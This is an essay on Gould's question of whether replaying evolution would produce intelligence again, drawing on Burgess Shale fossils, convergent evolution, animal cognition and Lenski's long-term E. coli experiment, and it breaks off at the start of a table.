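# Gould's "Replaying the Tape of Life": Would Evolution Produce Intelligence Again?

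## Gould's thought experiment and the fossils behind it

"Replaying life's tape" is a thought experiment about whether evolution would take the same course again. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould introduced it in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a popular book on the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life to some moment in the deep past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected the second run to look very different from the first, and thought it highly unlikely to produce anything with a humanlike mind. Biologists and philosophers have argued with him ever since, some about the fossils and some about what exactly he had claimed.

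From the early 1970s, Gould and several colleagues modelled the history of life on computers, where a simulation is easy to rerun. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Sepkoski (2016) argues that this work was the literal inspiration for the tape metaphor.

### The Burgess Shale as a lottery

The Burgess Shale is about 508 million years old by current dating, though Gould gave 530 million in 1989. It formed shortly after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically short interval in which most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record. It is valuable because it preserves soft-bodied animals, which usually rot without a trace. Charles Walcott, head of the Smithsonian Institution, found it in 1909 and assigned its animals to groups that are still alive. In the 1970s and 1980s, Harry Whittington of Cambridge and two of his students, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris, reexamined the specimens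 and described anatomies that didn't seem to fit any known group. *Opabinia* had five eyes and a nozzle at the front of its head. *Anomalocaris*, the largest animal of its time, had a circular jaw.

Gould drew from this a claim about disparity, the range of different body designs in a group, as distinct from its number of species. (An elephant, a tree and an ant are more disparate than three species of mouse.) He counted about twenty-five basic designs among the Burgess arthropods, the animals with jointed legs, and four of these designs founded lasting groups. He also found many new phyla, the broadest groupings of animals by body plan. As Berry (1998) points out in *Wonderful Crucible*, Gould's table put nine of 28 restudied animals into previously undescribed phyla, and biologists recognise only about 35 phyla today. On this reading, disparity peaked almost at the start, then most designs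 died out and the few that remained gave rise to many species.

Gould acknowledged that that pattern does not by itself make history a matter of luck, because the losers might have been badly built. Suppose ten designs out of a hundred survive. If they survive because they are better built, the same ten will survive every replay. If they survive by luck, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten, each leading to a different world. Gould favored luck, by which he meant that a design could survive a sudden catastrophe because a feature that had evolved for another purpose happened to help. Every extinction still had a cause.

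Gould's evidence for luck was that the survivors had no apparent advantage. He argued that nobody looking at the living Burgess fauna could have predicted which lineages would survive. *Sanctacaris*, a relative of spiders, was known from half a dozen specimens, while the common and sleek *Marrella* left no descendants. He rightly added that it is circular to call the survivors better adapted because they survived. But failing to find an advantage in a flattened fossil is poor evidence that there was none, and Gould conceded that "we do not know for sure that the Burgess decimation was a lottery".

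One of Gould's own examples, the priapulids, can be used for or against his argument. These burrowing worms were abundant in the Burgess sea and had about as many genera there as the polychaetes, or bristle worms. Today there are some 8,000 polychaete species and about fifteen priapulid species, most of which live in cold, deep or otherwise marginal places. Gould saw no reason why a replay should not reverse the result. Berry draws nearly the opposite lesson. In his account, polychaetes and others pushed the priapulids out of the good habitats, as one would expect from ordinary competition, yet the priapulids survived five mass extinctions. He observes that phyla generally seem to survive.

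Gould saved his best example, *Pikaia*, for the last pages. It was a ribbon-shaped swimmer about two inches long, which Walcott had classed as a polychaete worm. Its zigzag bands of muscle and the stiffening rod along its back led Conway Morris to recognise it as a chordate, a member of the phylum that includes the vertebrates. Only about thirty specimens were known when Gould wrote, and he thought no one would have given it good odds of surviving. If *Pikaia* does not survive the replay, he wrote, "we are wiped out of future history", along with sharks and robins.

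Gould did not mean that *Pikaia* was literally the ancestor of vertebrates, and he accepted that other chordates must have lived in Cambrian seas. Palaeontologists confirmed this in 1999, when they described fish-like animals from Chengjiang in China, in rocks about ten million years older than the Burgess Shale. So the fate of the vertebrates did not depend on *Pikaia* alone, and the example works only if *Pikaia* stands for all the early chordates.

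### What he predicted

Gould makes three predictions in *Wonderful Life* that readers tend to treat as one. He is emphatic about our own species. If the tape were replayed a million times from the Burgess, he writes, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". He is almost as firm about the living world as a whole, writing that any replay would go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". In the preface, he puts the chance that "anything like human intelligence would grace the replay" at "vanishingly small".

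Late in the book, Gould imagines a boundary between what the laws of nature make predictable and what depends on history. He suspects that the origin of life was virtually inevitable, and he expects mobile animals to be bilaterally symmetrical. He places *Homo sapiens* well inside the realm of history. When he asks where the origin of "self-conscious intelligence in any form" belongs, he answers, "I simply do not know," and adds only that the Earth has never come close a second time. This is hard to reconcile with the preface, unless "human intelligence" there means something much narrower than intelligence in general.

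The difference matters because a world of unfamiliar animals could still include an intelligent one. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith made roughly this point in The New York Review of Books in 1992. He agreed that nobody could predict which phyla would come to dominate the Earth, and that a replay would not produce our five fingers and thirty-two teeth again. He would bet on eyes evolving again, since they have evolved many times. He did not accept that thinking creatures of some kind were unlikely, but said he did not know whether they would evolve.

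### Rewind, or rewind and alter

The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould describes the experiment in two different ways. In the preface the tape runs again "from an identical starting point". Elsewhere Gould writes that if you "alter any early event, ever so slightly", evolution takes another channel. The first version tests whether the same beginning can lead to different ends, while the second tests whether small differences at the beginning grow into large ones.

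A strict determinist will find a replay from identical starting conditions trivial. As the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers writes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, the same state under the same laws must give the same history, humans included. To avoid this objection, one can appeal to quantum chance or change the starting conditions too slightly for any observer to notice. Maynard Smith imagined moving a single Cambrian animal two feet to its left to satisfy the determinists.

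Beatty, in his later essay *Replaying Life's Tape: No Miracles Required*, holds that Gould meant an identical start, and he bases this on *Pikaia*. Gould wrote that his key experiment "begins with the Burgess fauna intact" and tests whether a fresh round of extinction would spare the same groups. Starting with *Pikaia* already dead would assume that it could easily have died, which is the point in question. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, think Gould mostly had altered starts in mind. There is support for both readings in Gould's text. The difference matters in practice because biologists who run evolution in the laboratory have to choose between identical and differing ancestors.

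In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) distinguishes two senses of contingency that correspond to the two replays. P(O | S) is the probability of an outcome O given a starting state S.

- **Unpredictability:** P(O | S) is well below 1. The same start can lead to O or to something else.
- **Causal dependence:** P(O | S and E) differs greatly from P(O | S and not-E), where E is some event that might or might not have happened. What comes out depends on what went before.

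A marble at the bottom of a bowl is contingent in neither sense. It ends up there from any point inside the rim, so you can't infer from its position where it started. Whales lack legs, as fish do, but their anatomy still shows evidence of their four-legged ancestors in a rudimentary pelvis that selection has not removed. Beatty traces the two senses to different sources. Random mutation and the order in which mutations arise allow the same past to lead to different futures, while inherited limits on variation make the future depend on the past. The two usually work together in evolution, and Blount and colleagues describe a contingent outcome as one that depends on a history that did not have to happen.

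*Pikaia* can illustrate this with numbers. Gould guessed that about nine in ten major Burgess lineages died out. Let S be the intact fauna, C the survival of the chordates and H the appearance of humans, and suppose that chordates had no special advantage. Then P(C | S) = 0.1, and P(H | S and not-C) = 0, so humans are contingent in both senses. A one-in-ten chance is not "vanishingly small", but Gould reaches that conclusion by adding later steps that could each have failed, namely the move onto land, the rise of the mammals and the origin of our species in Africa. If each of the four steps had a one-in-ten chance, the combined probability would be one in ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

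Now replace humans with intelligence in any lineage, I. The sum changes:

P(I | S) = 0.1 × P(I | S and C) + 0.9 × P(I | S and not-C)

The last term is the chance of intelligence in a world without vertebrates. In his preface, Gould in effect sets it close to zero, but nothing in the Burgess Shale shows whether he is right. Even within the chordates, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that led to us leaves out every other path to intelligence.

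Whether other routes exist is a question about convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Conway Morris later based his case on convergence. Parallelism is convergence through genes or developmental machinery inherited from a common ancestor. Blount and colleagues call both convergence because they are often hard to tell apart in nature. But the distinction matters for a replay. If two lineages evolved the same trait using machinery they both inherited, that shows what is likely once the machinery exists, but it is much weaker evidence about a replay that starts before the machinery evolved.

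### Were the "weird wonders" so weird?

Evidence against Gould's fossil premise began to appear soon after he published. Conway Morris had reconstructed *Hallucigenia* upside down, walking on stiff spines with a row of tubes along its back. The tubes were legs, and the Swedish palaeontologist Lars Ramsköld found the second row. The animal is a relative of the living velvet worms. Palaeontologists also reclassified *Anomalocaris* as a primitive arthropod and placed *Opabinia* on the same evolutionary tree.

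Many of these moves rely on the idea of a stem group, which consists of early side branches off the line that leads to a living group, with some of its features but not all. Ostachuk (2024), in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, defends an unorthodox theory of evolution, but his survey of current classifications is a reasonable guide to the result. *Canadaspis*, *Waptia* and *Yohoia* now sit on or near the arthropod stem. Specialists now agree that *Marrella* belongs on the arthropod tree but still disagree about where. Some place it close to the trilobites and the spiders' relatives, and others on the branch that includes insects and crustaceans.

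This undermines a count of new phyla, but it weakens the case for disparity less than it seems to, because related animals can have very different anatomies, as bats and whales do among mammals. Gould argued in the journal *Paleobiology* in 1991 that a family tree records only descent, so someone would have to measure disparity, which is a distance between anatomies.

Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills did so the following year, in *Science*. They scored Cambrian and living arthropods on a common list of anatomical characters and calculated how much the animals differed. The Cambrian arthropods were about as disparate as living ones. Gould and Mike Foote answered that this equality was remarkable enough, since the Cambrian animals had reached the modern range early and half a billion years of further evolution had added little to it. That answer seems fair, but it is a retreat from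 the claim in *Wonderful Life* that the range was widest near the beginning. The measurements do not support that claim for arthropods, the group on which the book relies most.

Conway Morris later attacked Gould's *Wonderful Life*, the book that had made him famous. He is close to being its hero, and in 1985 he had made a similar argument himself, writing that if the clock went back, the successful body plans might include wiwaxiids, slug-like animals covered in scales, instead of molluscs. But in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) he argued that the Burgess animals were much less strange than Gould had claimed, that competition explains much of which animals survived, and that contingency is real but of little importance. He thought that if whales were lost, some other large, fast filter-feeder would evolve. He was interested in the likelihood of "a particular property, say consciousness",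 rather than the fate of any one lineage.

Reviewers mostly accepted the reclassification but were less enthusiastic about the rest. Fortey, writing in the London Review of Books, complained that no newcomer could guess from the book that its author had ever held the views he was attacking. But Fortey agreed with Gould that survival in the great extinctions had much to do with luck, and his agreement carries some weight because he had helped produce the measurements that weakened Gould's case. *Lystrosaurus* and some related four-legged animals were among the few land survivors at the end of the Permian period, long after the Burgess. Fortey wrote that if a different animal had survived in its place, it is hard to believe that later history would have been a simple replay.

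Gould answered Conway Morris in *Natural History* magazine that winter and continued to defend contingency. He had said in 1989 that one could accept his picture of early disparity and still believe the best designs won. One can also reject that picture and still accept contingency. If the early range of designs was only as wide as today's, a different set of survivors would change the world less than he supposed, which somewhat weakens his case for a radically different biosphere. The doubt that *Homo sapiens* would evolve again remains, because it needs only a long chain of events that could have gone otherwise. The idea that survival was a lottery is still a conjecture. Berry's observation that phyla tend to survive counts against it at the largest scale, and the Permian survivors count in its favour at smaller scales.

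Disparity was never the right evidence for whether intelligence would evolve again. In *Contingency and Convergence*, his 1998 review of *The Crucible of Creation*, Foote suggested a more direct test, which compares how long conditions have favoured a biological property with how long that property has existed. A short lag suggests that the property was more or less bound to appear, and a long one that it depended on an unlikely event. Reefs fall in the middle, since they have often taken millions of years to return after an extinction. Foote takes consciousness to be a recent arrival, so the test rates it as highly contingent. This result is weak because nobody knows when conditions on Earth first favoured a mind like ours. If they did so only recently, the lag was short, which would suggest that consciousness was more or less bound to appear.

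## Convergent evolution in nature, and whether intelligence is an example

Conway Morris set out his full case from convergence in *Life's Solution* (2003), subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. He argues that very few of the conceivable ways to build a protein, an eye or a body work, and that natural selection pushes populations towards those few from many starting points, so different histories end in similar places. Blount and colleagues quote his line that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

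On this view, an extinction changes which lineage evolves a design and when, but some lineage still evolves it, so any replay should produce animals that see, fly and think. (The loneliness in the subtitle comes from a separate belief that planets suitable for life may be very rare.) The argument is strongest where physics explains why there are few options. A large, fast swimmer, for example, has to be streamlined to reduce drag, whatever its ancestors looked like.

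### Eyes, frogs and flying dinosaurs

The usual example is the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a layer of light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates have one and so do octopuses and squid, although their last common ancestor had at most simple organs for sensing light. Christianity Today's *Everything That Rises Must Converge* (2004) called the two eyes "almost point-for-point identical", which overstates the similarity. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, creating a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind the cells. The vertebrate retina also grows out of the embryo's brain, while the octopus eye forms from its skin. These differences support Conway Morris's argument because they are good evidence that the two lineages evolved their eyes separately. Some box jellyfish have camera eyes too,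 as he notes in *The Cambrian "explosion" of metazoans and molecular biology* (2003). Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that evolved light-detecting organs. These organs fall into six types, from simple eyespots to camera eyes, and each type has evolved at least five times.

Conway Morris's essay *Evolution* (2010) compares the frogs of Madagascar and Asia, which separately evolved burrowers, tree-dwellers, rock-dwellers and inhabitants of fast streams. Even their tadpoles are alike. Asia has no counterpart to the mantellas, Madagascar's small, poisonous frogs, but Conway Morris finds one in the American tropics, where the poison-arrow frogs independently evolved bright colours and toxic skin. Both groups get many of their poisons from the ants and other small arthropods they eat. The match is striking,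 but Conway Morris has no rule for how far away he may look for a counterpart. One could just as well count the lack of one in Asia as a replay that came out differently.

Conway Morris's other case is flight among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs that include *Tyrannosaurus* and the ancestors of birds. He counts at least two origins of flight in the group and thinks there may have been four. *Rahonavis* lived in Madagascar alongside true birds, and palaeontologists first took it for one, but he follows later work that places it with the relatives of *Velociraptor*. *Microraptor* had four wings and probably glided. Conway Morris acknowledges the objection that flight may have been likely only for theropods, which already had feathers and walked on two legs, and that theropods may have been a fluke. He answers with *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile more closely related to crocodiles, whose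 body closely resembled that of the ostrich-like dinosaurs. But *Effigia* and the theropods had inherited a great deal from the same early reptiles, so the same objection applies to those ancestors.

### Lineages as replays

Comparative biologists treat each lineage that enters a given environment as one run of the tape. The runs begin with different ancestors, so they are closer to Gould's altered replay than to his identical one. If the lineages still evolve the same trait, that trait did not depend much on history.

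The anole lizards of the Caribbean are the best-known example of convergent evolution. Anoles on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have evolved much the same set of specialists. Species that live on twigs have short legs and creep, while those that live low on tree trunks have long legs and run and jump. Jonathan Losos and colleagues worked out the family tree in 1998 and found that specialists of the same kind on different islands are mostly not close relatives, so they must have evolved largely separately on each island.

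The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs inside dead wood, dig them out and eat them. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grub out with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks, and Blount and colleagues argue that each animal's ancestry shaped its solution. Whether this pair counts as convergence depends on how one describes it, because the two animals independently evolved to eat grubs out of wood but use different body parts to do it.

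Conway Morris's evidence is largely a list of cases in which convergence occurred, which doesn't show how often it failed to occur under similar conditions. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and kept ordinary teeth. Blount and colleagues point out that one could just as easily list designs that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, the platypus, octopuses and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). They also cite New Zealand as a reason to doubt that Earth-like planets would have Earth-like animals. Its only native land mammals were bats, and its animals came to include moas, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages on the ground.

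In 2006 Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Davis, reviewed 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and another 55 that had evolved more than once, including eyes, venom injection and multicellular bodies. As Live Science reported, most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones came much later. Vermeij attributed this mainly to lost evidence. If several ancient lineages evolved the same trait and all but one died out without leaving fossils, the trait would look unique. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he expects photosynthesis, seeds, bones and even human language to appear again in a replay, at different times and in somewhat different forms.

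Language, however, is the exception in his own data. It is recent, so lost evidence is a poor explanation for why we know of only one case.

Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, surveyed ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. The number of reports fell as the animals became less related, steeply for anatomy but much less for behaviour and physiology. If ancestry made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives, because there are many more pairs of distant relatives than of close ones. Biologists may look for repeats more often among close relatives, so the pattern may partly reflect where they looked. Still, the weaker effect for behaviour slightly strengthens the case for convergent intelligence, since we judge intelligence by what animals do.

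Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, found no effect of ancestry on how much lineages converged. They compared ten lineages of fish, spanning some 40 million years of divergence, that had independently moved into springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which poisons respiration. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they counted the genes whose activity in the gills had shifted in the same way. The count ranged from zero to 412, out of 11,390 genes. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more of these shifts, but closer relatives shared no more than distant ones. Some lineages may therefore fail to converge because their environments were less alike than they seemed. But the result may not hold for lineages that begin with different cell machinery, because hydrogen sulfide attacks machinery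 that all these fish had inherited, and the main defences against it are also ancient and shared.

### When repetition supports Gould

In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, the philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue that many famous convergences are not evidence against Gould. Gould believed that early accidents settled how the bodies of each major group develop, and that selection has had to work within those limits. He would therefore expect related lineages to evolve similar features independently. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", and they reserve "true convergence" for repetition that does not depend on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. By this standard, the anoles are poor evidence because the similar forms all evolved from anoles. The marsupial versions of the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel have a similar weakness,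 since they and the animals they resemble all evolved from mammals. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, which required ants to exist first.

In their view, a repeated trait should be specific to count as evidence against Gould, because something as vague as "avoids predators" is bound to recur. It should also have evolved through different developmental mechanisms and depend only on common conditions, such as light or water. A few traits that meet these standards are stronger evidence than dozens of weaker cases.

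Eyes are a good example of convergent evolution, because light is everywhere and optics allows only a few good designs. It is less certain that the machinery behind them evolved independently. Flies and mice both use a version of the gene *Pax-6* to start building an eye, and their common ancestor probably had that gene and both main types of light-sensitive cell. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on the mouse gene in the legs and wings of fruit flies, and the flies grew extra eyes there. These were fly eyes, with many small lenses. So the gene starts the process but does not determine what kind of eye results, and Powell and Mariscal conclude that it does not explain why camera eyes evolved repeatedly. They leave open whether the light-sensitive cell itself would evolve again.

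Selection on many traits at once may be another reason why separately evolved eyes use the same genes. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated lineages that had to evolve a new organ by changing the activity of regulatory genes, which control other genes. In their model CX = z, where X lists the genes' activity levels, z lists the traits that selection favours and C gives the effect of each gene on each trait. Suppose there are two genes and one trait, which requires x₁ + x₂ = 10. Separate lineages can then settle on any of infinitely many combinations of activity levels. If a second trait requires x₁ − x₂ = 4, the only solution is x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3. In simulations with 50 regulatory genes, lineages that started far apart ended with similar activity levels when selection acted on many traits at once. A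 complex organ may therefore use the same genes in separate lineages even if their common ancestor had no simple version of it. But all the simulated lineages started with the same 50 genes, and they stayed further apart when the effects of the genes could also evolve.

How much Powell and Mariscal's objection matters depends on where the replay starts. Gould started his with the Burgess animals, which must already have had *Pax-6* and nerve cells, so every replay would have them too. For his question, the objection is therefore strongest against convergence within groups that arose later, such as lizards and mammals, which might never have existed if other Burgess animals had survived. The objection applies much more widely to life on another planet, where we can't assume any of this inheritance. Simple ancestors already contain much of what complex structures need, and Conway Morris calls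 this "inherency". He counts it in favour of predictability, but it supports only predictions that start from those ancestors.

### Crows, dolphins and octopuses

Intelligence is harder to assess than eyes because people mean different things by it. A review from the National Center for Science Education describes a plant biologist who defines it as "adaptively variable behavior", and the reviewer questions whether any living thing lacks that. A more useful meaning is flexible problem-solving, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems by learning, planning or combining what one already knows.

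New Caledonian crows in the wild make hooked tools from twigs and use them to get insects out of wood. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that a captive crow named Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food. Biologists later saw wild-caught crows bend twigs in much the same way, so Betty may have been less inventive than she seemed. In a 2018 experiment, Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave crows pieces of stick too short to reach some food, and several birds fitted the pieces together without training.

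Crows do this with a forebrain that looks very different from ours. Much of the mammalian forebrain is a layered sheet, the cortex, while the corresponding region in birds consists mostly of clusters of cells. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and anatomists have long disagreed about whether both groups inherited the same circuits from it and then rearranged them. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 address this question.

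Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits that process sensory information work in similar ways in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. The team concluded that these circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types by the genes they use. Birds and mammals share most of their inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, while many of the excitatory neurons have diverged. Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and found that some neurons in the bird forebrain closely match neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Together, the papers make a good case that birds and mammals evolved their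 advanced circuits independently but from partly inherited components, so the convergence involves a good deal of parallelism.

Dolphins are much closer relatives of ours. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, puts their last common ancestor with us at about 85 million years ago and notes that it had a small brain. In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino put marks on two captive bottlenose dolphins, which then used mirrors to inspect the marks. Some wild dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts while searching the seabed for food, and they seem to learn this from their mothers.

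Octopuses, though, matter more to Gould's question than crows or dolphins do. Crows, dolphins and humans are all vertebrates, and none of them would exist if the early chordates had died out. The octopus lineage separated from ours about 600 million years ago, before the Burgess animals lived. A common octopus has around 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and captive octopuses can learn to open jars. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carried halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later assembled them into a shelter.

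Octopuses are therefore evidence about P(I | S and not-C), the chance of intelligence in a world without vertebrates. Gould in effect set this chance close to zero, which looks too low if intelligence means flexible problem-solving. But one common explanation of octopus intelligence is that their ancestors lost their shells and had to outwit fish. If that is right, octopuses might not have become intelligent in a world without vertebrates.

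### Why only one lineage has technology

Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, defines human-like intelligence much more narrowly, as the ability to build a radio telescope. He thinks the fossil record gives no reason to expect it to evolve twice. He argues that people see a trend towards bigger brains because they start with the species that has the largest brain for its size and trace its ancestors. Doing the same with elephants would show a trend towards longer noses. On most branches that split off from our own, relative brain size stayed about the same. Birds, dolphins and the group that includes carnivores and hoofed mammals are exceptions, which he attributes to the genes and brains they share with us.

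He adds that if human-like intelligence were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently, but none did. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand all spent tens of millions of years in isolation or close to it. The magazine Nautilus treats Madagascar's lemurs as a guide to what primates would have become without monkeys and apes, and no lemur came close to developing technology. South America did produce capuchin monkeys that crack nuts with stones, but their ancestors already had primate hands and brains when they arrived from Africa.

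This is a real but small test. If the four landmasses were independent trials, each with a chance p of producing human-like intelligence, the probability that all four fail would be (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. The four failures are therefore evidence against near-certainty, but with a one-in-four chance on each landmass, all four would still fail about a third of the time. Conway Morris can also reply that inevitable intelligence might still take longer to evolve than these landmasses had before humans arrived and ended the trials.

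The biologist Ernst Mayr used a much larger count in a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan had argued that there may be many paths to intelligence, each unlikely but together fairly probable. Mayr answered that of more than 28 animal phyla, only the chordates and, "doubtfully", the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) had evolved intelligence, and that only one small part of the chordates had evolved high intelligence. He also counted plants, fungi and bacteria as failures. But a brain uses a lot of energy, and a fungus would have little use for one, so most of these lineages were not real tests of whether intelligence tends to evolve.

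Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish flexible problem-solving, which has evolved several times, from cumulative technology, which is known only in hominins. In cumulative technology, each generation adds to what it learned from the last until nobody could invent the result alone. Radio telescopes depend on this process, and our species existed for some 300,000 years before building them, with much the same brains throughout. Other animals have some of the abilities it requires. In 2024 Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from trained bees how to open a two-step puzzle box that no untrained bee had managed to open alone. But bumblebees are not known to build on what earlier generations learned.

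Conway Morris takes the intelligence of some birds and dolphins as a sign that evolution would have produced something like us anyway. Lineweaver draws the opposite conclusion from dolphins, which have had large brains for about 20 million years and have built nothing. He is right that a large brain is not enough, but dolphins have no hands and live in water, where they can't make fire, so they are a poor guide to what an intelligent land animal with hands would do.

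Conway Morris's later work makes his inference harder to defend. *The Runes of Evolution* (2015) mostly adds to the catalogue. In *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds* (2022), he still thinks evolution is predictable, but he treats the continuity between animal minds and ours as a myth. If there is no such continuity, crows and dolphins are not partial versions of us, and the repeated evolution of minds like theirs is weak evidence that minds like ours would evolve again.

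The lack of a second case is also only weak evidence that technology is improbable. Hominins developed it so recently that other lineages have had almost no time to follow, and a species that already has technology may prevent others from developing it. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) similarly argues that the first successful organisms to live on light may have shut out later ones, even if these could have evolved easily.

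## Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Biologists start every run of a laboratory experiment themselves, so they can count the populations that had the chance to evolve a trait and failed, which nobody can do for wild lineages. The biologist Richard Lenski began a small version of Gould's replay experiment more than a year before *Wonderful Life* came out, although Gould wrote in the book that "we can't possibly perform the experiment".

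### Three designs

Most replay experiments use microbes, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing. Blount and colleagues divide the experiments into three designs. In the simplest, the parallel replay, several populations start from the same ancestor and evolve under the same conditions. Any differences among the populations at the end must come from chance, such as which mutations arose and in what order.

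Biologists use an analytic replay, the design closest to Gould's rewinding of the tape, to find out why one population evolved as it did. They freeze samples of the population as it evolves, then thaw samples from different dates and let each evolve again. If the original outcome recurs more often from later samples than from earlier ones, something that happened in between made it more likely.

In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve separately and then face the same new environment. In a well-known example published in 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, which had spent 2,000 generations living on glucose, and moved the clones to another sugar, maltose. At first the clones differed greatly in fitness, which biologists measure by growing two strains together and comparing how fast they multiply.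 The team started three populations from each clone and kept all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations. By then their fitness was much the same, so selection had largely erased the effect of their different histories. More of the difference in cell size remained, and cell size was less closely related to fitness.

### Twelve flasks

Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) began in 1988 with twelve populations founded from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six or seven generations, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. The strain cannot exchange genes, so all the variation comes from new mutations.

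The experiment is still running. According to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, it moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 and had reached 82,000 generations by the time Barrick brought it back to Michigan State in 2025. At 20 years per generation, the same number of human generations would take about 1.6 million years.

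The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways. All became much fitter than their ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly. They grow faster, have larger cells and start growing sooner after each transfer. As Blount (2011) notes in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, all twelve lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. Mutations built up in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position within a gene.

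The populations also differ from one another. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied about a hundred times more on maltose and lactose than on glucose. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. One split into two types before generation 6,000, and both still lived in the same flask when Blount wrote. One type grows faster on glucose, while the other survives better once the glucose is gone, partly by feeding on dead cells of the first type.

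### The flask that turned cloudy

The medium also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. The microbiologist Bernard Davis had added citrate to the recipe in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories copied the recipe even though they didn't need so much citrate. *E. coli* cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, which microbiologists use to help identify the species. For years, none of the twelve populations could use the citrate.

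In January 2003, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. Researchers suspected contamination, so they discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within weeks it was cloudy again. The cells were *E. coli*, carried mutations specific to that population, and were growing on citrate. Cells that could grow weakly on citrate had first appeared at around 31,000 generations. More than twenty years later, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

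Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations. The ability might require one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or it might depend on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. If a single rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should be equally likely to evolve the ability again. If earlier mutations mattered, recent samples should be more likely to evolve it.

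Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among another 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones that dated from the first 15,000 generations. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that, across all the replays, 13 of 270 clones produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 clones dated from generation 20,000 or later.

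So the population had acquired at least one potentiating mutation, and probably two or more. A potentiating mutation is an earlier mutation that makes a later innovation possible or more likely. By generation 20,000, three lineages coexisted in the flask. In the lineage that later evolved citrate use, 8 of 37 clones produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lineages combined. All three may therefore have shared one potentiating mutation, with another arising later in the successful lineage. The trait was contingent in both of Beatty's senses, since it was unlikely even in clones from the successful lineage and its chances depended on what had happened before.

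The innovation came from a copying error. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, the error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which put a copy of *citT* next to the switch of a neighbouring gene that is on when oxygen is present. The cells could then take in citrate, but only in exchange for succinate, another useful food. They grew so poorly on citrate that they remained rare for more than a thousand generations. Further mutations improved their growth on citrate, including one that activated a second transporter, which brings the succinate back into the cell.

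### A benefit that came and went

Blount's replays did not show what the earlier mutations had done. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested this by inserting the new *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and into clones from many points in the population's history. They then grew each altered strain in competition with an otherwise matching strain without the arrangement. The table gives their estimates for the line that led to the citrate users.

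| Age of the clones | Effect of the first citrate mutation on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
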